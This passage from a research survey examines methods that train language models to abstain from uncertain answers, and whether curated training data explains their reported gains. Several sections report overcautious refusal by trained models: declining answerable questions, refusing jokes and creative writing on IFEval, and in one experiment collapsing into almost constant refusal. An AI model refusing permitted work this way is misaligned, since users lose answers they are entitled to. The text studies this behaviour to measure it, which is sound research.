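A more recent comparison appears to contradict the idea that knowledge-based labels help. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on question sets in which "I don't know" replaced either a random 30% of the answers or the answer to every question the base model had got wrong. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward for abstaining. The table shows results for Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small IBM model, on medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and competition mathematics (MATH). The last column can be calculated from the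 others.

| Test and training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, untrained | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 48% |
| MedMCQA, random labels | 39.0% | 40.0% | 21.0% | 49% |
| MedMCQA, knowledge-based labels | 47.0% | 45.0% | 8.0% | 51% |
| MATH, untrained | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 46% |
| MATH, random labels | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 57% |
| MATH, knowledge-based labels | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% | 39% |

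Jha and colleagues conclude that random labels worked better on both tests, but on MedMCQA this depends on the measure. Random labels led to fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, and accuracy on answered questions hardly differed from the untrained model's. Abstaining at random would produce the same pattern. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a 2-point gap between the two kinds of labels is too small to show that either kind is better.

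The gap on MATH is large enough to take more seriously, but the two training sets also differed in how much they taught the model to abstain. The model abstained on about 60% of questions after SFT with knowledge-based labels and about 30% after SFT with random labels. Jha and colleagues think the model couldn't recover from this during reinforcement learning, and they suggest limiting abstentions to between 20% and 30% of the data. Reinforcement learning also obscures the effect of the labels, since on its own it raised accuracy on MATH to 66% with no abstentions. A fair control would match the number of abstentions, as Kang and colleagues did, and report the results before reinforcement learning.

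### "I don't know" in place of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues tried relabeling on their training set of half Known and half Unknown examples. They replaced the gold answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know" and trained PaLM 2-S again. They report the share of questions the model answered and its accuracy on those questions. The shares of all questions given below are calculated from these two figures.

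| Answers to Unknown training questions | Accuracy on answered questions | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, early stopping | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know", early stopping | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Gold, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", 50 epochs | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, relabeling raised accuracy on answered questions by almost 19 points. Per 100 questions, the model gave about 7 fewer correct answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer. A user who would give up one correct answer to avoid five wrong ones should prefer the relabeled model.

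This abstention was also selective. If both models were equally accurate on the questions the relabeled model answered, plain SFT was right on only about 16% of the questions the relabeled model declined, compared with the 43% expected from random abstention. The assumption may not hold exactly, because relabeling could also have changed the answers.

The relabeled model could not have relied on some kinds of question being harder than others, for example by declining questions about where a place is and answering questions about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues had set the share of Unknown examples within each relation, so the kind of question did not predict the label. The model must have used something about the particular name, though this could have been a crude cue, such as how rare the name looked.

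The relabeled model's accuracy on answered questions didn't fall between early stopping and epoch 50, while the accuracy of the model trained on gold answers fell by 4 points. The relabeled model never had to learn the unknown facts, and filtering prevents late damage in the same way. In a long training run, some of relabeling's advantage over plain SFT may therefore come from preventing forgetting rather than from teaching the model when to abstain.

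### Where a 42-point gain comes from

Long answers make it harder to separate these effects, because a model can either decline the whole prompt or leave out individual claims. Recall Rewrite teaches both. It shortened most gold answers only slightly and turned 302 of 3,467 into refusals. After this training, Qwen3-4B declined to write 252 of 500 biographies, which helped raise its FActScore from 34.1 to 76.4.

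Becker and colleagues also trained a version with only 100 refusals in the data. The model declined to answer about 66 people and scored 49.7, so a third of the refusals gave a little over a third of the gain. Both runs filtered the claims in the same way, so the number of refusals alone has a large effect on the score, and it is easy to overlook in a description of the method.

A different experiment held the refusals at 302 and the ordinary answers at 1,777, and varied which claims the ordinary answers contained:

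| Known share of the claims that need knowledge | FActScore | People declined, of 500 | Supported share of claims, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.9 | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 38.7 | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 38.4 | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, yet one declined 214 people and another declined 4. The blind-guess account from Kang and colleagues could explain this difference. If the ordinary answers contain unknown claims, the training data pairs many unfamiliar prompts with confident answers, which outweigh the refusals. Without those claims, the unfamiliar prompts in the data are mostly paired with refusals.

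Relabeling and filtering therefore interact. A researcher who added the refusals to a baseline's training data but left the other answers unfiltered might conclude that relabeling has almost no effect. The experiment also gives the best evidence so far that it matters whether the claims are known, although its main effect was on how often the model declined. Excluding refusals, FActScore would be about 47 when all the claims were known and 37 when half were, a gap of 10 points instead of 31. The ordinary answers with only known claims were also longer, averaging 16.5 claims against 13.8 and 12.6. The experiment covers only one base model and one dataset.

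Comparing the methods only on people for whom both gave answers removes the advantage of declining the difficult ones. Standard SFT and Recall Rewrite both answered for 248 people. On average, standard SFT made 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per person, and Recall Rewrite made 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims.

| Measure | Standard SFT | Recall Rewrite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, refusals count as supported | 34.1 | 76.4 | 42 points |
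| Supported share of the claims in all answers given | 36.0% | 56.2% | 20 points |
| Supported share for the 248 people both answered | 49% | 56% | 8 points |

The last row is calculated from the rounded averages. It pools all the claims, so long answers count for more than they do in FActScore. The 248 people are also the ones Recall Rewrite answered about, and its answers about them were 40% shorter than standard SFT's. Some of the remaining 8 points could come from leaving out obscure details. But cutting standard SFT's claims at random to the same length would leave 8.9 true and 9.4 false ones, so Recall Rewrite's omissions were somewhat selective.

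The same averages and the totals for all 500 people show what the model gained and gave up through each kind of restraint:

| What Recall Rewrite did | False claims avoided | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|
| Declined people whom standard SFT answered for | about 5,100 | about 1,400 |
| Wrote shorter answers about the others | about 1,900 | about 1,100 |

Declining was the more selective of the two. About 22% of standard SFT's claims were true for the people the Recall Rewrite model declined to write about, compared with 49% for the rest. So the model had learned a good deal about when to abstain on biographies of little-known people.

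### Needless abstention

Biography tests favor cautious models because many of the people are obscure. UnknownBench tests whether a model declines too little or too much, using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones have false premises (FalseQA) or mention things that don't exist (NEC and RefuNQ). Becker and colleagues report the share of unanswerable questions each model declined and the share of its refusals that were justified. These two figures are enough to calculate the share of answerable questions it declined.

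| Test | Unanswerable, declined: standard SFT | Unanswerable, declined: Recall Rewrite | Answerable, declined: standard SFT | Answerable, declined: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| NEC | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite declined about twice as many answerable questions as standard SFT on all three tests. The gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions widened by 5 to 8 points on NEC and RefuNQ and narrowed slightly on FalseQA. Here the model mostly abstained more, and at best became modestly better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

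Some of its needless refusals come from errors in the training data. The rewriting model was supposed to refuse only if too little known content remained, but in 7 of the 302 cases it refused even though no claim had been removed. One of these prompts said that all pizzas are food and that the writer had eaten no food that day, then asked whether the writer had eaten pizza. In 114 cases, at most a quarter of the claims that need knowledge had failed the test. Code was especially vulnerable to such errors. For example, a program for generating a number sequence became a refusal because one of its 16 claims, about which numbers can serve as an index, had failed.

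The trained model also refused requests that need no particular knowledge. On IFEval, a benchmark of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Its training data had included a refusal of "Tell me a funny joke!" On the 30 refused prompts, its accuracy was 13%, against 67% for standard SFT. The two models did equally well on the rest.

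Well-known subjects were affected less often. On WildHalu, the benchmark of real-world entities, Recall Rewrite declined 55 of 500 prompts. Standard SFT's answers to 8 of those 55 were at least 70% true, including one about the blood thinner Lovenox in which all 21 claims were correct. Becker and colleagues suggest never allowing a refusal when no claim has been removed, but that would fix only the 7 clearest cases.

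### Graded labels

Any test of knowledge needs a threshold, and a threshold that counts too much as unknown teaches needless abstention. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with a score. The base model, Llama 3.2-3B, answers each training question five times, with three different solved examples in the prompt each time. The knowledge score KS is the share of answers that a judge model accepts. The score then sets the weight of the example in the training loss:

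w = (5 × KS + 1)/6

A question the model always answers correctly has a weight of 1, and one it never answers correctly has a weight of one sixth. The training text includes a special "I don't know" marker after the gold answer only if the score is zero. As in the main version of *R-Tuning*, the model still gives an answer, and the marker means that the user should not rely on it.

This rule produces far fewer "I don't know" labels than a rule based on a single attempt would. On HaluEval (general questions), 48% of the training questions had a score of zero, while the distribution of scores implies that one sampled answer would have been wrong for about 69%. The corresponding figures were 67% and about 87% on MedQA (medicine), and 14% and about 35% on SciQ (science).

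For comparison, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* also trained a version of *R-Tuning* that uses the same marker. In the table, the shares of correct answers that were marked are reported figures, while the shares of wrong answers that were marked are calculated from the reported accuracy and the marker's precision.

| Test | Correct answers marked: *R-Tuning* | Correct answers marked: weighted method | Wrong answers marked: *R-Tuning* | Wrong answers marked: weighted method |
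|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 11% | 90% | 56% |
| MedQA | 75% | 22% | 90% | 51% |
| SciQ | 44% | 4% | 74% | 22% |

The weighted method gave far fewer needless warnings, but it also missed many more errors. On MedQA it was clearly better at separating right from wrong answers, since *R-Tuning* attached a warning to nearly every answer. On SciQ it gave no warning on 78% of the wrong answers, so much of its advantage there comes from giving few warnings. Choosing between the two methods on SciQ would require comparing them at the same rate of warnings.

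In an ablation with the same labels but equal weights for all examples, the model marked 22% of its correct answers on HaluEval, 42% on MedQA and 8% on SciQ. Most of the reduction in this share relative to *R-Tuning* therefore occurred without the new loss's weighting, and the stricter labels are the likely cause. The rest may not reflect a better use of graded knowledge. Every example with a marker has a score of zero and hence the lowest weight, so the weighting also weakens the training signal for abstaining. Equal weights with fewer markers might have a similar effect.

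Training on the marker lowered accuracy slightly when marked answers were scored like any others. Averaged over the three tests, Llama 3.2-3B scored 38.0% with plain SFT, 39.2% with the weighted loss alone, and 37.0% with the weighted loss and markers. Qwen2.5-3B scored 39.8%, 41.2% and 40.0% in the same order. The weighting seems to have improved the answers slightly, and teaching the models to express doubt seems to have erased most of that gain for Qwen and more than all of it for Llama.

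## Do gains credited to the training objective survive equal data and equal coverage?

Researchers who use reinforcement learning often have no curated dataset to disclose. They give every method the same questions, and the model writes its own answers during training. The reward determines which of those answers the model learns from, and that selection depends on what the model knows.

### TruthRL and what its baselines learned from

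The best-known case is TruthRL, which penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. Wei and colleagues trained with it on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that come with web pages, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved text in the prompt. The table gives averages over the four sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without retrieval. Coverage and risk can be calculated from the other two columns.

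| Training | What the model learned from | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 85% | 62% |
| SFT | Gold answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 100% | 75% |
| *R-Tuning* (relabeled SFT) | Gold answers, or "I don't know" if all 256 samples failed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 53% | 63% |
| RFT | Its own reasoning, ending in the correct answer or in "I don't know" | 31.7% | 56.8% | 89% | 64% |
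| Binary reward | Its current answers, scored +1 if correct and −1 otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 63% |
| TruthRL | Its current answers, scored +1, 0 or −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 52% | 40% |

The relabeled model and TruthRL happened to have almost the same coverage, so comparing their risk is close to fair. Both runs also used the same questions and starting model. TruthRL's risk was 23 points lower than the relabeled model's, which was no better than the untrained model's.

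But the two runs also differed in the form of the answers. The SFT and relabeled models trained on bare answers, while TruthRL trained on full responses with reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the untrained model got 83.0% right and the SFT model only 16.3%. The relabeled model declined to answer 91.3% of the problems. Training on bare answers had apparently stopped these models from reasoning first, which would also lower their scores on the two question sets that require several steps. RFT (rejection-sampling fine-tuning) avoids this problem by training on the model's own reasoning, and its model still solved 79.5% of the GSM8K problems. RFT is the better SFT baseline, but its coverage was far higher than TruthRL's.

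The binary reward is the cleanest control for the objective, since it differs from TruthRL only in the score for abstaining. The model trained with it answered every question and got more right than TruthRL did. Suppose a confidence estimator then withheld this model's least certain answers until coverage fell to 52%. The model would match TruthRL if 88% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with the 63% expected if answers were withheld at random. Wei and colleagues did not test this, but a later study ran almost the same test.

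### How the reward filters and relabels

In GRPO, the gold answer is only a reference for the judge that scores the model's answers. The model never trains on the gold text, so it never has to imitate a fact it doesn't know. What it does learn from a question depends on the group of answers it samples. If a group of G answers has c correct and w wrong ones, and s is the standard deviation of their rewards, then the advantage of an abstention under TruthRL's reward is

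A<sub>abstain</sub> = (w − c)/(G × s)

A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. So training reinforces abstaining exactly when the wrong answers in the group outnumber the correct ones. The advantages for some groups of eight are:

| Group of eight | Each correct answer | Each abstention | Each wrong answer | Nearest curation step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
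| 8 wrong | – | – | 0 | Filtering |
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | – | +2.65 | −0.38 | Relabeling |
| 1 correct, 6 wrong, 1 abstention | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 | Relabeling and self-generation |
| 3 correct, 3 wrong, 2 abstentions | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 | Self-generation |
| 6 correct, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | +0.54 | −0.90 | −2.33 | Self-generation |
| 8 correct | 0 | – | – | Filtering |

If all eight answers are wrong, each reward equals the average, so the question contributes nothing to that update except the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If one of the eight is an abstention instead, it gets a large positive advantage, and the effect is much like replacing the gold answer with "I don't know".

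This relabeling can only happen if the model already abstains sometimes. Wei and colleagues' prompt instructs the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain, and the untrained Llama model did so on about 15% of the questions. The binary reward never relabels, because an abstention and a wrong answer both score −1. It still filters, because a group with no correct answer has no effect on training, whether or not it includes abstentions.

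The judge's mistakes also affect what counts as known. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a rule-based check, the trained model got 3.6% of CRAG questions wrong and essentially none right, and abstained on the rest. One likely reason is that the check rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, which would have made abstaining the better choice even on questions the model could answer.

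### A threshold that moves

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold from expected rewards. If a model is correct with probability p when it answers, answering earns an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 and abstaining earns 0, so abstaining is better whenever p is below one half.

This is a much stricter standard than SliCK's, under which a fact is Unknown only if the model never produces it. Take a fact that the model gets right in 10% of its samples and never with greedy decoding:

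| Rule | How it treats the fact |
|---|---|
| SliCK | Known (WeaklyKnown) |
| *R-Tuning*, one greedy answer | Unknown |
| Wei and colleagues' probe, 256 samples | Known, almost certainly |
| At least one correct answer among eight current samples | Unknown in 43% of groups |
| TruthRL's reward | Abstention reinforced in nearly every group that contains one |

*REIN* (2026) uses a test like the fourth. It counts a question as within the model's knowledge if at least one of a group of samples from the current model is correct. The paper notes that this boundary depends on the current model, the group size and the decoding settings.

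TruthRL's treatment of a question can also change during training, whereas R-Tuning's labels stay fixed. In the group with one correct answer and six wrong ones, the abstention has a positive advantage and the correct answer a larger one, so the model learns to give both more often. If correct answers come to outnumber wrong ones, abstaining gets a negative advantage and the model learns to do it less.

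Wei and colleagues observed some of this directly. Abstentions became more common over training in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups with at least one correct answer. They say the reward penalizes abstention in the second type of group, but this isn't quite right, because abstaining still has a positive advantage if most of the answers are wrong.

If a reward already relabels questions by what the model knows, adding explicit labels should make little difference. Wei and colleagues tested this with a reward that gives +1 for abstaining on questions the model had answered correctly in none of 256 earlier samples. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieval, adding these labels to the binary reward cut wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3% of questions. Adding them to TruthRL's reward left wrong answers almost unchanged (18.8% before, 18.9% after) and reduced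 correct ones from 44.4% to 42.1%. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the labels staying fixed as the model learns, but redundancy between the labels and TruthRL's reward would also explain it.

Pan and colleagues avoid fixed labels by adding 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is now the share of correct answers among those the model attempted in the current group. In a single training run, this improved little on TruthRL's simpler reward. Their model had a better abstention score than TruthRL on only 17 of 31 datasets and better accuracy on 11 of 24.

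Other recent methods also build a test of knowledge into the reward. *KARL* (2026) estimates what the model knows from the answers sampled during training, and presents this as a replacement for relabeling the dataset beforehand. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search the web, measures how often an earlier checkpoint answers each question correctly. It rewards abstaining more on questions with a lower success rate, and lowers that reward when the model abstains more than the success rates predict. This is relabeling with graded labels, although the answers in the dataset stay the same. A baseline with a fixed reward lacks this information about what the model knows on each question.

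### Filtering the questions themselves

Reinforcement learning can also involve ordinary filtering if, before training, researchers remove questions that the model always or never gets right. Wei and colleagues describe no such step for TruthRL. Pan and colleagues reused its training set and report that it has 656 questions, many of them beyond the model's knowledge, so the unknown questions evidently stayed in.

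Some methods filter during training instead. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discards every group that lacks either a correct or a wrong answer. That includes the group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, from which TruthRL learns most strongly to abstain. The baseline is GRPO with a fixed reward for expressing uncertainty. Zeng, Huang and colleagues left data construction out of this baseline because it "would confound the comparison of reward mechanisms". But UCPO's own filter reintroduces a difference in data, so the two methods start with the same questions but learn abstention from different ones.

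Which questions remain after filtering could matter a great deal. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, with a penalty for wrong answers. The mixture was hard enough that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of attempting an answer on 500 held-out questions of the easier kind fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. It had not forgotten the answers, since it was still right 94 to 97% of the time when forced to respond.

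In a control run, Che and colleagues removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 in all three repetitions. Removing the hard questions from the training set should have a similar effect, so an undisclosed filter could determine whether a method appears to work or to collapse into constant refusal. The experiment was an extreme case because the model chose between answering and refusing with a single designated first token, and free-form refusals may behave differently. TruthRL probably avoided this collapse because answering was worthwhile on average. With retrieval, the untrained Llama model got 48.8% of CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong.

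Not every filter changes what a model learns. Some training recipes discard groups of answers that all receive the same reward and sample new groups until the batch is full. Che and colleagues prove that this does not change the reward's expected effect per generated answer. Each training step has a larger effect but requires more answers, so the filtered run would have an advantage in a comparison at equal numbers of steps but not at equal numbers of generated answers.

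They also found that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty a researcher chose. Once a model abstains almost always, a typical group of eight responses contains at most one answer. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right or −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should teach a model to answer only if it is at least 82% likely to be right, but the effective threshold becomes 50%. TruthRL's threshold is unaffected because its penalty of 1 already implies 50%.

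### The same questions and the same coverage

The most careful comparison so far is the 2026 abstention study by Zhang and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without retrieval, separately on random samples of 10,000 factual questions from Natural Questions (NQ), 10,000 from TriviaQA and 5,000 from PopQA. They did not filter the questions by what the model knew. For each model and dataset, every method started from the same model and trained on the same questions.

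They first compared TruthRL with its own starting model, using a confidence estimator to bring the two to equal coverage. To find the source of any difference, they used their formula for risk, which starts from r<sub>0</sub>/c and subtracts one term for answering ability (G<sub>ans</sub>) and one for distinguishing ability (G<sub>dis</sub>, the share of withheld questions that the starting model had got wrong). For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, coverage was 72.7%, and the starting model's risk without abstention works out at about 39.8%. The formula then gives:

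| Method | r<sub>0</sub>/c | G<sub>ans</sub> | ((1 − c)/c) × G<sub>dis</sub> | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 54.7 | 6.1 | 0.376 × 86.2 = 32.4 | 16.2% |
| Starting model with semantic entropy | 54.7 | 0 | 0.376 × 86.8 = 32.6 | 22.1% |

Semantic entropy is the strongest of the three estimators used here. It samples ten more answers, groups them by meaning, and computes −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers, so the score is low when the answers agree. TruthRL had the lower risk in this example, but none of the difference came from better choices about which answers to withhold.

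The averages over all nine combinations follow the same pattern. Distinguishing ability was 84.29% for TruthRL and 84.64% for the starting model with semantic entropy. TruthRL's answering ability was positive in every case and averaged 5.07 points. The result depends heavily on how confidence is estimated. With the probability of the answer as the confidence score, the starting model's distinguishing ability was only 59.47%, and TruthRL would have seemed much better at abstaining on the right questions.

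The formula doesn't fully separate causes. It scores each abstention by the answer the starting model would have given, because TruthRL gives no answer to check. If training taught the model an answer that it then declined to give, the formula counts the abstention as good.

If better answers explain TruthRL's advantage, training for accuracy alone should produce them too. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained each model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then withheld its least confident answers. They call this TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). Wei and colleagues had used the same reward for their binary baseline, so only the threshold is new. The table averages risk over the nine combinations, always at the coverage of the method in the first column. The probe scores each answer from the model's hidden states.

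| Method | Its own risk | Starting model with probe | TAPS with probe | TAPS with semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Tuning* | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% | 22.8% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% | 27.4% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% | 25.5% |

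With the probe, TAPS's mean risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 points lower than *R-Tuning*'s and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. The advantage over TruthRL is the least certain. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons: all nine on Qwen3-8B, but only 8 of 18 on the other two models, where TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower on average. The 27 comparisons also aren't independent, because each of the nine TAPS models is compared with three versions of TruthRL. Against the standard version, which gives a reward of 0 for abstaining, TAPS won six of nine by an average of 0.9 points. The two methods seem about equal on two models, and TAPS seems clearly ahead on Qwen3-8B.

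The rewards in TAPS and TruthRL also curate the data in similar ways. Neither method learns from gold text or from groups in which every answer is wrong. TruthRL also relabels data by reinforcing abstentions, but in this experiment that gave no overall advantage over the separate probe used in TAPS. The probe is an extra component, but it required no new labels because it learned from answers to the same training questions.

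The comparison with *R-Tuning* is less well matched, even though the questions were identical. *R-Tuning* trained for four epochs on every gold answer, including those the model didn't know, which the reinforcement learning methods never did. Its risk was higher than that of the starting model with a probe, where only the probe was trained. Some of the 8.1-point gap could therefore be damage from training on unknown facts or on short answers without reasoning, so the gap is weak evidence about expressions of doubt as a method.

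UCPO's poor result is harder to explain, because it did well in its own paper. Zeng and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with UCPO correctly answered 61% of the MATH500 mathematics problems it attempted, compared with 41% for the baseline with a fixed reward of 0.2. UCPO's coverage was also slightly higher, at about 74% against 69%, if their F1 score has its usual definition. On PopQA, however, UCPO answered about twice as many questions as TruthRL with both Qwen models, and its risk was 61% and 72%. UCPO's filter might cause this by discarding groups without a correct answer, since PopQA has many obscure facts and the model would rarely learn to abstain on them. But UCPO answered far fewer NQ questions than TruthRL with the same two models, so the filter can't be the whole explanation.

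TAPS had a probe and TruthRL did not, so for Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues also fitted a probe to TruthRL's answers and used it to withhold more of them. Neither method then had lower risk at every coverage level. Their curves largely overlapped on TriviaQA. On NQ and PopQA, TruthRL with a probe sometimes had lower risk at low coverage, while TAPS had lower risk near TruthRL's original coverage. Abstention training might still benefit a user who wants few but very reliable answers, even on Qwen3-8B, the model where TAPS won every main comparison.

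Coverage is easier to adjust with TAPS than with TruthRL. TAPS's threshold can be set to any coverage after training, whereas TruthRL's coverage varied by less than 5 points across the three abstention rewards in eight of nine cases. Wei and colleagues had found a larger effect on CRAG with retrieval, where the same three rewards gave abstention rates of 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%. Retrieval may explain the difference, but no one has tested this.

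Accuracy training raised the share of correct answers in every case, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but for Llama it often made the model's own confidence signals less reliable. The probe was more stable, since Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. Accuracy training still lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons at equal coverage, by an average of 3.6 points. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning here therefore survives equal data and equal coverage, but it doesn't depend on rewarding abstention.

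### Preference optimization

Preference methods make it easier to hold the text constant, because the pairs exist before training starts. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced FactTune, which sampled several answers per prompt from Llama-1 7B and scored each for truthfulness. One version (FS) checks claims against Wikipedia. The other (MC) turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers, and uses the share that agree as the model's confidence. In every pair, the higher-scoring answer is the preferred one for DPO.

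The reported baseline is the model after SFT on *all* the sampled answers and before DPO, so it had the same generated text as the full method. The table shows the number of claims per biography for 59 people who were not in the training data.

| Base model and training | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT on all answers | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Llama-1, FactTune-FS | 14.8 | 3.8 |
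| Llama-1, FactTune-MC | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama-2, SFT on all answers | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama-2, FactTune-FS | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama-2, FactTune-MC | 11.3 | 2.1 |

Shorter answers can't explain the FS result, since the FS models made more correct claims and fewer wrong ones. The gains were smaller on medical questions, where the share of correct claims rose from 63.0% to 70.7% for Llama-1 and from 63.5% to 78.3% for Llama-2.

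The Llama-2 models also trained on text from Llama-1, so their data wasn't strictly self-generated, but this was true of the baseline too and doesn't favor either side. A more important difference is that DPO used the truthfulness scores and SFT did not. Tian and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a model trained by SFT on only the highest-scoring answers. Filtering of this kind helps a good deal by itself, so without that comparison, the gain could come from the scores or from the way DPO uses them.

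Wei and colleagues' experiments allow a rough version of the missing comparison. Their RFT and DPO baselines both used the model's own answers, selected by correctness, and both favored "I don't know" on questions that none of 256 samples had answered correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieval, RFT had 91% coverage and 59% risk, while DPO had 92% coverage and 55% risk. With similar information and nearly equal coverage, the preference objective lowered risk by about 3 points.

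Fresh data made a much larger difference. Wei and colleagues repeated DPO, each time using new preference pairs from the latest model. After three rounds, the model answered 44.3% of questions correctly and 31.7% incorrectly, compared with 41.0% and 51.1% after ordinary DPO. But it had also trained for longer, and a fourth round undid most of the improvement. A model trained with TruthRL, which samples new answers throughout training, answered about as many correctly (44.4%) and 18.8% incorrectly.

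FLAME, a later method, also gained more from its SFT data than from the factuality reward in its DPO stage. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) tested several preference methods on factual questions unlike their training data and found them ineffective. It attributes this to the training changing the models too little. FactTune's tests used new people and medical conditions but the same kinds of prompt as in training, so its large gains may not carry over to other questions.

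## Which published comparisons reported the steps

Five questions show what a published comparison can support:

1. Does the paper describe the curation step?
2. Does it give the test of knowledge and the cutoff?
3. Does it say how much data the step removed or relabeled?
4. Did the baseline train on the same data?
5. Did any control arm isolate the step?

The table applies these questions to ten comparisons, nine of which earlier sections described. The tenth comes from *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which presents the relabeling method CRaFT. All ten papers describe the step, so the second column names it. The last column rates only the main comparison. "Not matched" means the paper discloses the step but the baseline was trained on different data.

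| Method | Curation step | Test and cutoff | Amount changed | Baseline's data | Control arm | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Tuning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) | Relabeling | One answer, which must match the gold answer | Shown only in charts | Same questions and gold answers, no certainty text | None with random labels | Not matched |
| FactTune (Tian and colleagues) | Ranking of generated answers | Wikipedia check, or agreement among 20 samples | No answers dropped | Same generated answers, no scores | None | Not matched |
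| FLAME (Lin and colleagues) | Self-generation | None; a model picks out the factual prompts | 1,013 of 3,200 prompts | Same prompts, human answers | In the pilot only | Not matched |
| CRaFT (Zhu and colleagues) | Filtering and relabeling | Correctness, certainty and change during training; cutoff not stated | Four in five training answers relabeled | Same number of raw examples, chosen at random | For the choice of examples | Not matched |
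| UNIT-cut (Wu and colleagues) | Filtering of claims | The most uncertain quarter | 25% of claims | Same questions, unfiltered answers | None | Not matched |
| Filtered self-generation (Newman and colleagues) | Self-generation and filtering | Wikipedia check, or a probe | All versions cut to the same number of claims | Gold text, repeated more often | Random filter | Not matched |
| TruthRL (Wei and colleagues) | Relabeling and self-generation, through the reward | Reward of 0 for abstaining | Varies during training | Same questions, gold answers | Binary reward | Not matched |
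| Recall Rewrite (Becker and colleagues) | Filtering and relabeling | Five questions per claim, two answers each | 302 of 3,467 answers became refusals | Same prompts, gold answers | Share of known claims varied | Not matched |
| Weighted fine-tuning (*What Models Know, How Well They Know It*) | Relabeling and weighting | Five answers; unknown if all are wrong | 48%, 67% and 14% of three datasets | Same questions, no marker or weights | Equal weights | Not matched |
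| TAPS (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) | Self-generation, through the reward | None for the training data | No questions filtered by knowledge | Same questions and starting model | Starting model at equal coverage | Matched for TruthRL |

All ten papers report their curation step, but only the main comparison of TAPS with TruthRL uses the same questions and starting model for both methods and compares them at equal coverage. For the other nine, a reader can usually find out that the data differ, but can't tell from the main result how much the difference matters.

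Some of the nine comparisons came closer to a matched baseline than others. FactTune's baseline lacked only the truthfulness scores, while FLAME's had different answers to almost a third of its prompts.

Six of the nine comparisons include an experiment that isolates some part of the method. These experiments tend to support a narrower claim than the main result does. For example, running weighted fine-tuning with equal weights tests the effect of the weighting but not of the "I don't know" marker. These experiments are a good place to start for a reader who wants to know what caused a gain.

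### Why a cutoff does not give the amount

Papers more often state their rule for what counts as unknown than how many examples the rule changed. The same rule can change very different amounts of data, depending on how the researchers check answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* shows this by scoring the same five answers per question in three ways. The table gives the share of training questions that would get an "I don't know" marker because all five answers count as wrong.

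| Dataset | Exact match | Word overlap | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 67% | 50% | 48% |
| MedQA | 88% | 80% | 67% |
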